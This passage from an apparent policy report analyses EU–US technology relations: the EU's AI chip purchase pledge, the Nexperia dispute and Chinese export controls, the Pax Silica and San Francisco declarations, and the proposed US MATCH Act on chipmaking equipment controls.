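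Šefčovič also presented the purchases as a way to secure a steady supply, and said access to AI chips was one of the first things he raised with the Americans. His concern was understandable, since the Diffusion Rule had restricted chip exports to 17 member states only months before. But the joint statement does not guarantee deliveries, and European orders have no priority at TSMC.

Critics see the pledge as a step away from technological sovereignty. According to an analysis on the news site EUbusiness, it runs counter to the European Chips Act of 2023, which was meant to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. Calcara and Meyers see a similar contradiction in the EU's plans for large AI data centres, which it promotes in the name of sovereignty but will probably fill with American-designed chips.

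This criticism is less convincing for the next few years, because Europe has no competing chip to buy and refusing American ones would reduce its computing power without making it more independent. The criticism becomes stronger later, if a European company develops a competitive AI chip. Public buyers may hesitate to choose the European chip while Washington expects them to spend $40 billion on American products, and data centres that have built their software around Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch.

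The purchase pledge therefore seems to place little burden on the EU, at least for now. The burden of the security undertaking is harder to judge because it depends on rules that Washington has yet to write. The undertaking to "maintain" requirements in line with American ones also has no end date, whereas the EU's tariff cuts lapse at the end of 2029 unless the EU renews them.

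## Nexperia and the cost of Chinese retaliation

In the autumn of 2025, weeks after the EU and the United States published their trade deal, the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China restricted the company's exports within days, and car factories as far away as Mexico ran short of parts.

### Simple chips, made in Europe and finished in China

Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and other basic components that switch or regulate current in cars and household appliances, and it sells more than 100 billion of them a year. Controls on advanced AI chips do not cover these products, but Nexperia was drawn into the dispute because of its owner. NXP, the Dutch chipmaker that grew out of Philips, sold the business to Chinese investors in 2017, and Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, took a majority stake in 2019.

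According to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament of 19 November, Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where its workers cut them into chips, package them and test them. About 70% of the European output went through China.

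The letter also exaggerates in calling Nexperia the last producer of such "legacy" chips with factories in Europe, since Infineon and STMicroelectronics make older types of chip there too. But carmakers test and approve each component before they use it, so they could not replace Nexperia's chips quickly.

### The 50% rule

When BIS puts a company on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it goods that fall under American law. Until September 2025 this requirement applied only to the listed company, so separately incorporated subsidiaries could still buy without a licence. The Affiliates Rule extended the restriction to any company in which listed firms together own at least 50%, so two listed firms with stakes of 30% and 20% would be enough.

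BIS had listed Wingtech on 2 December 2024, according to Baker McKenzie, and Wingtech owned all of Nexperia through a subsidiary. Nexperia would therefore have needed licences for American equipment, software and materials, even though its own products were not the target.

Most of the dates below come from the timeline in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025), which Vincent Karremans, then the Dutch minister of economic affairs, sent to parliament. Zhang Xuezheng was chief executive of Nexperia.

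| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | American officials tell the Dutch that Nexperia will almost certainly have to replace Zhang Xuezheng |
| 18 September | The ministry receives the first reports that he is moving money and technology out of Nexperia |
| 25 September | Karremans decides in principle to intervene |
| 29 September | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule |
| 30 September | Karremans issues his order |
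| 1 October | Nexperia executives go to court, which suspends Zhang Xuezheng within a day |
| 4 October | China requires licences for everything Nexperia exports from its Chinese sites |
| 7 October | The court places all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator |
| 1 November | The White House announces that China will let the exports resume |
| 10 November | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year |
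| 19 November | Karremans suspends his order |

### A law from 1952

Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before. It lets a minister give orders to keep goods available "in preparation for emergencies". His order left Nexperia's ownership unchanged but allowed him, for up to a year, to block decisions that could harm the company's production or know-how, such as moving equipment abroad. Normal production and exports continued.

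*Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris* (2025) asked which emergency justified this. Karremans answered that a serious threat to economic security can count as one, and that the emergency only has to be conceivable. He argued that if Nexperia's factories left Europe, European industry would depend wholly on other countries for these chips, and a supply disruption like that of the Covid-19 pandemic would then do considerable damage. On such a broad reading, a minister could use the act for many other companies. Karremans said he had looked at alternatives and found none that would work. Investment screening did not apply because there was no acquisition.

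The court case was legally separate. The executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate mismanagement. They had evidence that Zhang Xuezheng had made Nexperia order $200 million of wafers, about three times what it needed, from another of his companies. The judges said this "bordered on recklessness", according to DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

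The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) denied that the government had been involved in the suspension of Nexperia's chief executive, which judges had ordered. Two weeks later, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, acknowledged that the state had joined the case and supported the executives' request to suspend him.

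### What is known about the American role

The strongest evidence of American pressure comes from the court's ruling, which quotes minutes of the June meeting. Officials from the State Department's nonproliferation bureau called it "problematic" that the Chinese owner was still chief executive. "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced," they said, DutchNews reports. The Dutch government has confirmed that it was seeking an exemption for Nexperia from the Affiliates Rule. It also told Washington about the order almost at once because of that rule.

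Karremans told MPs in written answers that American authorities had played no role at all in his decision, and that earlier talks had mainly concerned Dutch worries about the rule (*Vragen van de leden Kouwenhouven en Saris*; Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025). He also pointed out that the rule had come out a day before his order. The timing proves little, since the ministry had warned Nexperia about the coming restrictions in early June. His better argument is that he decided a week after the first reports about Zhang Xuezheng, whose conduct also alarmed an independent court.

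No public document shows that the United States asked for the order. Those who believe it did are inferring this from the June minutes and the timing, which van Gerven (2025) also emphasises in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*.

The evidence for an indirect influence is stronger. In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found indications that Zhang Xuezheng had changed Nexperia's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" without consulting his colleagues (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). The American rule thus seems to have prompted him to move assets out of the company, which in turn prompted the Dutch order. If so, Karremans could be right that the decision was his own, even though American policy indirectly led to it.

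### Empty shelves at the carmakers

Karremans accepts that his order was one reason for China's measure of 4 October. The measure was formally a licence requirement, although many reports called it an export ban. Licences were so slow and uncertain that deliveries dried up.

Honda stopped production at its car plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and later estimated that the shortage would cost it 150 billion yen, about $1 billion, in operating profit for the year. In Portugal, Bosch cut hours or suspended contracts for about 2,500 workers at its car-electronics plant in Braga. The Dutch government confirmed that some of Nexperia's customers had halted production, but gave no total.

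It is not clear how well Karremans had prepared for this. He told MPs that he had considered various scenarios, but would not describe them. He informed Germany and the United Kingdom on the day of the order because Nexperia has factories there, but told the European Commission only afterwards. In a Tweede Kamer debate on 4 December, an MP from the pro-European party Volt accepted the need to intervene but compared him to a driver who had accelerated without updating the navigation.

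A deal between Washington and Beijing eased the dispute. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China promised to let Nexperia's chips leave the country. Karremans suspended his order once Chinese authorities appeared to be granting permits, and called this a constructive step. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between its sites.

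### A company split in two

Nexperia remained divided after the truce between governments. In late October 2025 the head office had stopped sending wafers to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, over a payment dispute. In February 2026 the court described a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company that had severely disrupted production. It ordered a full investigation and kept its emergency measures in place. The Chinese subsidiary has since begun producing its own wafers, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

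Wingtech and Nexperia are now suing each other. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and others, according to the state newspaper China Daily (Zhang, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). A court in Dongguan has frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*). Techzine also lists an arbitration claim of up to $8 billion. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for setting up a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

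On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or pay penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech will appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to the Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. The officials deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations.

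The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the US suspension of the 50% rule only until 10 January 2027. Wingtech has lost its voting majority in Nexperia but still owns the shares, so if the rule returns, Nexperia will probably need an exemption or a new owner.

### Rare earths and the law on supply chains

China's restrictions on rare earths affected far more European companies than the Nexperia measure did. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are essential for the strong magnets in electric motors and precision machinery. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to the Global Rift newsletter *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

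In April 2025, two days after Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. The requirement, which is still in force, applies to buyers everywhere, including in Europe. By early June Chinese authorities had approved only about a quarter of the applications, according to CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, and several production lines in Europe had stopped.

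In October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule came out, China added five more metals to its export controls and copied the American technique of applying controls to foreign companies' exports. Companies outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export magnets and certain other materials if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, compared with the ordinary American threshold of 25%. A magnet maker in Japan selling €100,000 worth of magnets to a Dutch machine builder would have needed a licence if the magnets contained €100 worth of these rare earths. China also planned to review applications case by case when the materials were for making chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer, which includes all current AI chips.

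China suspended the October rules after the Trump–Xi meeting. In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the American suspension also ends, while the two countries negotiate a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The EU is not part of those negotiations, but its manufacturers would be affected if the talks failed.

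China can also pressure companies through its courts and regulators. Wingtech accuses Nexperia of helping to enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures", a phrase from China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions, which lets Chinese firms sue those who carry out such measures. Regulations on supply chain security from April 2026 allow the Chinese government to investigate foreign companies that discriminate against Chinese firms or break off normal business with them, and respond with restrictions on trade and investment. A European supplier that drops a Chinese customer to comply with an American rule could therefore face penalties in China.

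### Does alignment invite retaliation?

Opponents of alignment can cite the timing of China's export restrictions as evidence of retaliation. China restricted Nexperia's exports four days after the Dutch order, and in 2023 it announced controls on gallium and germanium three days after the Netherlands published its first regulation on ASML's DUV machines. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from servicing machines in China, Beijing might well respond again.

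But staying out of American controls has not protected Europe either. The EU had no part in the tariffs that preceded the rare earth controls of April 2025, yet its factories still stopped. The Nexperia order was meant to keep the production of ordinary car parts in Europe and copied no American control, so it was not alignment in the usual sense. China retaliated because the order restricted a Chinese owner, and would probably have done so even without the Affiliates Rule.

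Supporters of alignment draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that China could hurt European carmakers only because they depended on factories in Dongguan and on Chinese magnets, so Europe should side with the United States before that dependence grows. They are right about the cause, but matching American controls on AI chips and lithography machines would not give Europe a packaging plant or a magnet factory. Alignment would help if Washington offered supplies or protection in return, and in November 2025 it did get Nexperia's exports moving again. However, Washington was bargaining over its own interests, and as part of the deal it suspended the rule that had helped to start the dispute, while the Netherlands was left with a divided company and the lawsuits.

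At first, the Dongguan plant also depended on European wafers. Karremans wanted to preserve this mutual dependence because it gave each side a reason to keep supplying the other, but the Chinese subsidiary's own wafer production weakens it. Europe could restore some of the balance by packaging more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines, where Nexperia's plants kept running throughout the dispute, but new capacity takes time to build and carmakers would have to approve the parts again. The EU also has a law for responding to economic coercion, but did not use it.

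## The Pax Silica declaration: joining in June 2026, holding back in November

China could halt European car plants in 2025 because a few stages of the supply chain ran through Chinese factories. The US State Department launched Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") in December 2025 to offer allies supply chains for AI that rely less on China, from mines and power stations to data centres and AI models. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs.

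The EU attended the launch as a guest and signed the founding declaration in June 2026, after its member states argued about it for three months. In November the United States presented a second declaration, which dealt more directly with protecting technology. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed it.

### A page of intentions

The Pax Silica Declaration is little more than a page long. Its signatories "encourage", "believe", "seek" and "support", and in the firmest passage they "intend". The declaration specifies no deadlines or funding amounts, lists no controlled goods and creates no body to settle disputes. After consulting the State Department, the Commission confirmed that it is a political statement without legal force, as Bertuzzi reported in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026).

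*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) covers far more than chips. The signatories want to work together on energy, minerals refining, logistics, semiconductors, data networks and "frontier foundation models", meaning the most capable AI models. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to overcapacity and dumping, and cooperate on screening foreign investment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the State Department always described the initiative as more about AI than semiconductors, although the Indian press took it for a club of chipmaking countries.

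In one of the two passages that matter most for Europe, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner or specify who decides which countries qualify.

In the other, they agree that it is important to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. This is the closest the declaration comes to export controls, which it never names. The word "respective" limits the commitment, because it means each government enforces its own rules. If Washington cited this passage to stop ASML from servicing machines in China, the Dutch government could reply that it was already enforcing Dutch law.

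A sharper version of the text is also in circulation. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed it in December 2025 as the complete declaration:

| Subject | Australian government's text | NE Global's text |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | "excessive dependencies" | "coercive dependencies" |
| Protecting technology | "cooperation on the enforcement" of each side's policies | "coordinating the enforcement" of these policies |
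| Against whom | Not stated | "countries or entities of concern" |
| Data networks | "trusted information networks" | "only trusted information networks" |
| President Trump | Not mentioned | Credited with the call for a new economic diplomacy |

A government whose mobile operators still use Huawei equipment would find the Australian text much easier to sign. It is also the safer guide to what the founders agreed, because Australia was a founder and published the text the day after the summit. It is not clear which wording the EU signed in June.

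Helberg has since added practical projects, including a consortium of investors he announced in March 2026. In June he announced Pax Pass, which is meant to speed up AI-related cargo through Panama for members by approving shippers in advance and verifying what they send, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Pax Pass will probably matter more for heavy equipment and raw materials than for AI chips, which mostly travel by air.

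### Who signed, and when

Accounts of the launch disagree about who signed, especially about whether the Netherlands did. NE Global lists the Netherlands among the countries that signed on 12 December 2025, and the Elcano Royal Institute counts both it and the United Arab Emirates as founders. Both countries took part in the summit, which probably explains the confusion. The Australian government names only seven signatories: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Early in 2026, Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* noted that the Netherlands, which is crucial to chipmaking, had still not signed.

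The Government of the Netherlands (2026) has since announced that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed the declaration in Washington with Helberg present. The announcement gives the date as 23 July 2026, but this must be a mistake for 23 June. Stratfor's *Brussels Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, reported on 24 June that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined the day before.

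Sweden and Finland had already signed in the spring. Portugal followed within days of the June summit. Italy signed at the end of July, after what Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* describes as a few days of uncertainty caused by diplomatic tensions. That brings the number of member states that have signed individually to seven, and France is not among them. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology think tank, counts 25 signatories in total by August.

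The declaration has double signatures because it touches on both trade, where the EU acts for all its members, and matters that national governments decide, such as individual export licences.

### Three months of argument in Brussels

The Commission wanted the EU to join as a bloc, arguing that membership would help coordinate supply chains with like-minded countries and create openings for European companies. In a statement to the Council, quoted in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, it named six participants with which the EU already worked closely on digital policy: Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

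A joint signature would also make it harder for Washington to deal with member states one by one. Elcano had observed in January that the US National Security Strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage. By spring, several governments were moving ahead on their own, which added to the pressure on Brussels.

The Commission needed the member states' permission to begin talks with Washington but failed to get it on 27 March 2026. Most governments supported the plan, but Paulic's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission* reports that France would have voted against it. France feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests and that the United States would control its governance.

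France denied that it was the only member state behind the postponement. Its diplomats said that seven others had also asked for clarification and objected to Washington's refusal to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *France disputes that it is only EU country behind postponement* (2026).

Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland and Sweden called for a quick signature at the next meeting, on 16 April, according to Paulic's *Pax Silica—no new date for green light from EU27*. The Commission passed on American assurances that the declaration created no legal or financial obligations. France still wanted to know how much say the EU would have in running the initiative. In mid-May, RANE's *Brussels Enters Talks to Join U.S.-Led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described France as the last large member state holding out. French critics called Pax Silica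 an attempt to colonise Europe, Bertuzzi writes.

Other governments worried more about access to chips. *EU splits on US-led initiative* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU's main concern in April was a new American licensing regime for AI chips that would strain the single market. The AI Diffusion Rule had threatened to do the same a year earlier. It would have capped purchases by 17 member states, 11 of them in central and eastern Europe. These countries had the most to gain from a firm American promise of access.

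The declaration did not guarantee access to advanced chips, so the Commission looked for a guarantee elsewhere. It told the member states that it was joining on the understanding that the EU–US joint statement of August 2025 guarantees the EU's access to these chips. It would also ask Washington to confirm that there would be no export restrictions. But the joint statement does not guarantee access, because in it the United States promised only to try to ease chip sales.

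The Commission also promised to keep the Council informed, seek its guidance before Pax Silica meetings and preserve European unity. It stated that participation would not affect the Dual-use Regulation or the screening of foreign investment, and that Washington had confirmed that Pax Silica would not replace the work of the G7. These assurances were enough for France to let the matter proceed. However, most of them are promises by the Commission to the member states, and the United States did not change the declaration to include them.

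The member states' ambassadors approved the signature of the Pax Silica declaration without discussion on 3 June. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record, Permanent Representatives Committee* (2026) lists it as item 48.

*Binding Without Debating* (2026), an article on the German constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, calls the process democratically invisible because the European Parliament held no debate and no impact assessment was published. The complaint is fair, given how large the political implications are, but the procedure was not unusual. At the same meeting, the ambassadors authorised the Commission to sign a non-binding digital partnership with Brazil and to negotiate a similar text with South Korea. The article also goes too far in claiming that the EU "bound itself" to an American architecture, since the declaration is not binding.

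The Commission sent what its spokesman called a "senior official", according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026), whereas the Netherlands sent a minister to sign.

### "Digital sovereignty" and the order against Anthropic

According to *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (Brussels Report, 2026), Helberg thinks European talk of "digital sovereignty" is likely to lead to duplicated investment, and that allies should each contribute what they do best. The Commission, which adopted a package of measures on technological sovereignty in the same month, did not accept that sovereignty and cooperation were in conflict. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026), it wrote that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty. France disagreed with Helberg and saw dependence on American suppliers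 as part of the problem.

Helberg is right that duplication is expensive, and Europe could not reproduce the whole AI chip supply chain at a reasonable cost. But a second supplier is valuable if the first one stops delivering, even if it looks wasteful before then.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to block access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Europeans and even those living in the United States, The National reported. According to Anthropic, the department was worried that outsiders might compromise the models and get hold of them.

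The order covered citizens of Japan, Britain and Germany as well as China. Yet the Pax Silica Declaration encourages its signatories to work together on frontier models, among other technologies. A European company that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model through a decision in which its own government had no say.

When The National asked about the order, a State Department representative replied that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding". Helberg did not answer the newspaper's questions about Anthropic, but said the United States was managing the release of its most advanced models carefully so that attackers could not use them against friends and partners.

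The EU and four of its members signed that same month despite the dispute, so the dispute's effect on their confidence is hard to measure. But it made Helberg's argument against duplication harder to accept, because it showed that the United States might withhold a technology from its partners as well as its rivals. It also widened the European debate, which until then had mostly been about access to chips.

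At the summit on 25 June, the United States presented a separate statement on AI policy, which 35 countries signed. The statement favours policies that promote growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. The EU has the world's most extensive law on AI, so the statement fits poorly with its own policy. The Commission's announcement mentions only the supply chain declaration.

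### The San Francisco Declaration

The second declaration, the "San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity", followed on 15 November 2026. It proposes closer coordination on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chain security, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a critical article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

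*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

The first declaration was mainly about building supply chains together, while the new one gives more attention to protecting technology. Combs describes its purpose as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the partners agree to treat the protection of critical supply chains as "a shared endeavour". This goes further than each country enforcing its "respective policies". If one signatory's rules let a sensitive component reach China, the others would have better grounds to complain.

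The San Francisco text also provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Few European governments would object if the groups only exchanged information about smugglers. But if the groups begin to agree on which chips, machines and services need protection, they will be doing work that the EU does through its common control list and that the Wassenaar Arrangement can no longer do properly.

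Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. It also reported that EU countries had raised concerns about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risks to their regulatory autonomy.

Leaving "sensitive technology" undefined does little harm in a text about investment, but it matters more in one about preventing transfers, where the definition determines which exports a government is expected to stop. A broad reading could include the older DUV machines, spare parts and servicing that the Netherlands has been arguing about with Washington, and that the MATCH Act would restrict under American law.

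Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses human abilities in nearly every field. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) uses the phrase "super intelligence supply chains" in its headline. EU law has no such category. The AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" and adds stricter duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". A promise to protect the supply chain for superintelligence would therefore have had no clear meaning in European law, and it might have suggested that the EU endorsed building such systems.

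The objection about regulatory autonomy probably mattered most. In June the Commission had won over the hesitant governments by assuring them that Pax Silica would not affect export controls or investment screening. It could hardly repeat this assurance for a declaration on preventing technology transfer, which governments prevent mainly through these two tools.

The ten signatories in San Francisco were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, which had all joined by February 2026. None of the countries that joined later signed, including those outside the EU, such as Norway and the Philippines. In the Philippines, the initiative had become a domestic dispute. Tens of thousands of people were protesting against a planned AI and manufacturing hub the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*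 (Maxwell, 2026). Washington may have been content to start with a core group, although the Euronews report shows that it had tried to include the Europeans.

### What a signature has changed

Supporters of membership hope that the EU can shape the rules from inside. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* calls this the realistic version of sovereignty, since Europe cannot make the most advanced chips alone. There is little sign of such influence so far. Washington would not negotiate the first declaration in the spring, and went ahead with the second in November despite European objections. All six partners the Commission named in June as a reason for joining signed in San Francisco, so they will presumably discuss the protection of technology in working groups without the EU.

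Membership has not visibly improved access to chips either. Singapore is a founder of Pax Silica and signed in San Francisco. Four days later, the new BIS rule on AI chips took effect, requiring export licences for five countries, including Singapore. No EU member was on that list, although none had signed the second declaration. BIS also exempts 25 EU member states from American licences for chipmaking equipment, but not South Korea, another founder. BIS seems to base these decisions on the risk of smuggling and a country's own controls, much more than on whether the country has signed a declaration.

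Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a defence of the initiative from the Washington think tank ORF America, that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Signing in June did not require the EU to pass a law, spend money or change any export licence. It also gave European companies a chance to meet investors and governments at the summits. These meetings may lead to projects in minerals or packaging that Europe needs after the disputes over Nexperia and rare earths, though such projects would take years to show results.

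France's warning that the EU was accepting American terms looks exaggerated after November, because signing the declaration evidently did not oblige signatories to take the next step. Five months after joining, the EU declined that step, as did all seven member states that had signed separately, and Washington has not announced any penalty.

Still, the French were right that the United States writes the initiative's text and other governments decide whether to sign it. The EU was free to refuse in November, but it apparently could not get the wording changed enough to sign.

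By staying out, the EU also risks having no part in defining sensitive technology. If the working groups settle the definition, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom will have helped write it, and Washington may later ask the Europeans to accept it as it stands. The EU's best protection is that any definition covering lithography would be of little use without Dutch cooperation.

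## The MATCH Act: a US bill to make allies adopt the same controls

The EU has so far been able to decline to sign the San Francisco Declaration without penalty. The MATCH Act, a bill that the US Congress may pass before the end of 2026, would make refusing much harder. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment for China. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on their companies.

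Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors, five from each party. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version the same month.

### How the bill works

Baumgartner soon offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It works in four stages.

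In the first 90 days, the Commerce and State Departments, with the Departments of Energy and Defense, draw up two lists. One covers "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in large numbers at a quality close to the market leader's. The other covers factories, including advanced chip plants in China, plants of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC that American controls already restrict, and those of Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment.

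From the day the bill became law, the United States would ask every "allied supplier country" to refuse nearly all exports of the listed equipment to China, and nearly all exports of any kind to the listed factories. It would also ask them to require licences for servicing. A country counts as a supplier if it makes a listed component, and the bill requires the departments to consider optics and lasers. Germany would therefore probably count, because Zeiss makes optics and Trumpf makes lasers.

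By day 240 the departments must certify to Congress that all supplier countries have adopted these controls "or other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". Otherwise, they must name the countries that have not. The Commerce Secretary may extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy agree.

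Without the certification, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to exports from the countries it has named. The bill covers any item that "is or can be made" subject to American law. That includes foreign machines with any controlled American content, because the de minimis threshold is zero, and foreign machines containing a chip presumably made with American tools. BIS can already claim jurisdiction over most such machines, but it exempts 33 countries that run their own controls. The bill lists removing such exemptions as one method the department may use.

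Another method avoids the argument over jurisdiction almost entirely. ASML makes light sources in San Diego, and the department could allow their export to the Netherlands only on the condition that the finished machines do not go to China. The bill also requires BIS to write to the chief executives of the equipment makers, setting out their obligations and the penalties, which under existing law include up to 20 years in prison.

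An ally that complies later can get the American controls lifted, but the department must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its own controls, "including through licensing administration policies or practices". This would undo the compromise of 2024, when the Netherlands regained the power to decide on exports of older DUV machines by adding them to its control list. Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands would also have to refuse nearly all licence applications for these machines, and Washington would monitor whether it did.

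### What changed between the versions

The revised text gives allies more time and the licensing authorities a little more discretion.

| | As introduced, 2 April 2026 | Committee substitute, 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of equipment and factories | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | Day 240 | Day 300 |
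| Export licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no clear standard for granting it |
| DUV immersion machines | All of them, by name | Covered through entries in the BIS control list |
| Factories | Also Huawei, Hua Hong and many partners of listed firms | Huawei and Hua Hong no longer named |

Officials refuse every application under a policy of denial, but can make exceptions under a presumption of denial. The substitute's main provisions set no presumption against servicing, but a later clause requires the departments to certify that servicing licences go through "the same standard". This could mean the standard for exports, or that American and allied authorities must treat applications alike. Much of ASML's business in China would depend on which reading BIS chose.

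The extra time matters too. In 2023 the Dutch government took 177 days to bring its control list into force after announcing it, and the EU took almost exactly as long to turn the member states' commitments of May 2025 into its common list. Neither could have met a deadline of 150 days. With 240 days, an ally working at that pace would have about two months to agree to the controls before it had to start writing them into law.

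A third version is in the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which negotiators from both chambers released on 8 December. This version still presses allies to stop maintaining tools at Chinese chip factories, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports. The first reports do not mention its deadlines or licensing standards, so the 240-day deadline may have changed.

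### One machine in Shanghai

Suppose ASML delivered an NXT:1980i, one of the older DUV immersion machines, to an SMIC factory in Shanghai in 2021. The sale needed no licence at the time. SMIC now uses the machine for advanced chips, exposing each layer several times. Under the committee substitute, the following would happen:

1. Before the law takes effect, SMIC may use the machine and ASML may maintain it, mostly with engineers it has hired in China. ASML needs Dutch licences for some parts and know-how. American citizens have needed a licence to help such a factory since October 2022.

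2. By day 90 the machine is on the equipment list and the factory on the other one. Nothing changes yet for SMIC, which has a strong reason to order spare parts.

3. If the Dutch government agrees to Washington's request, ASML has to apply in The Hague for permission to continue servicing. The Dutch authorities will normally refuse to license new machines for the factory, and parts as well.

4. If the Dutch government declines, ASML needs an American licence. The bill defines servicing so broadly that it covers repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. A telephone call from Veldhoven about a misaligned lens could count.

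5. The department must also prohibit the shipment of parts to the factory from the Netherlands. Even with a licence for the repair, ASML's engineers might have nothing to repair the machine with.

No one has to switch the machine off, but how long it would keep running depends on SMIC's stock of parts and on what Chinese repair firms can do without ASML's software and data.

If the same machine were in SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, ASML could continue to service it. The bill exempts existing factories owned and operated by companies from outside the countries of concern. The exemption does not cover new plants, and it would end if SK Hynix sold the Wuxi plant to a Chinese buyer.

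### Status on 9 December 2026

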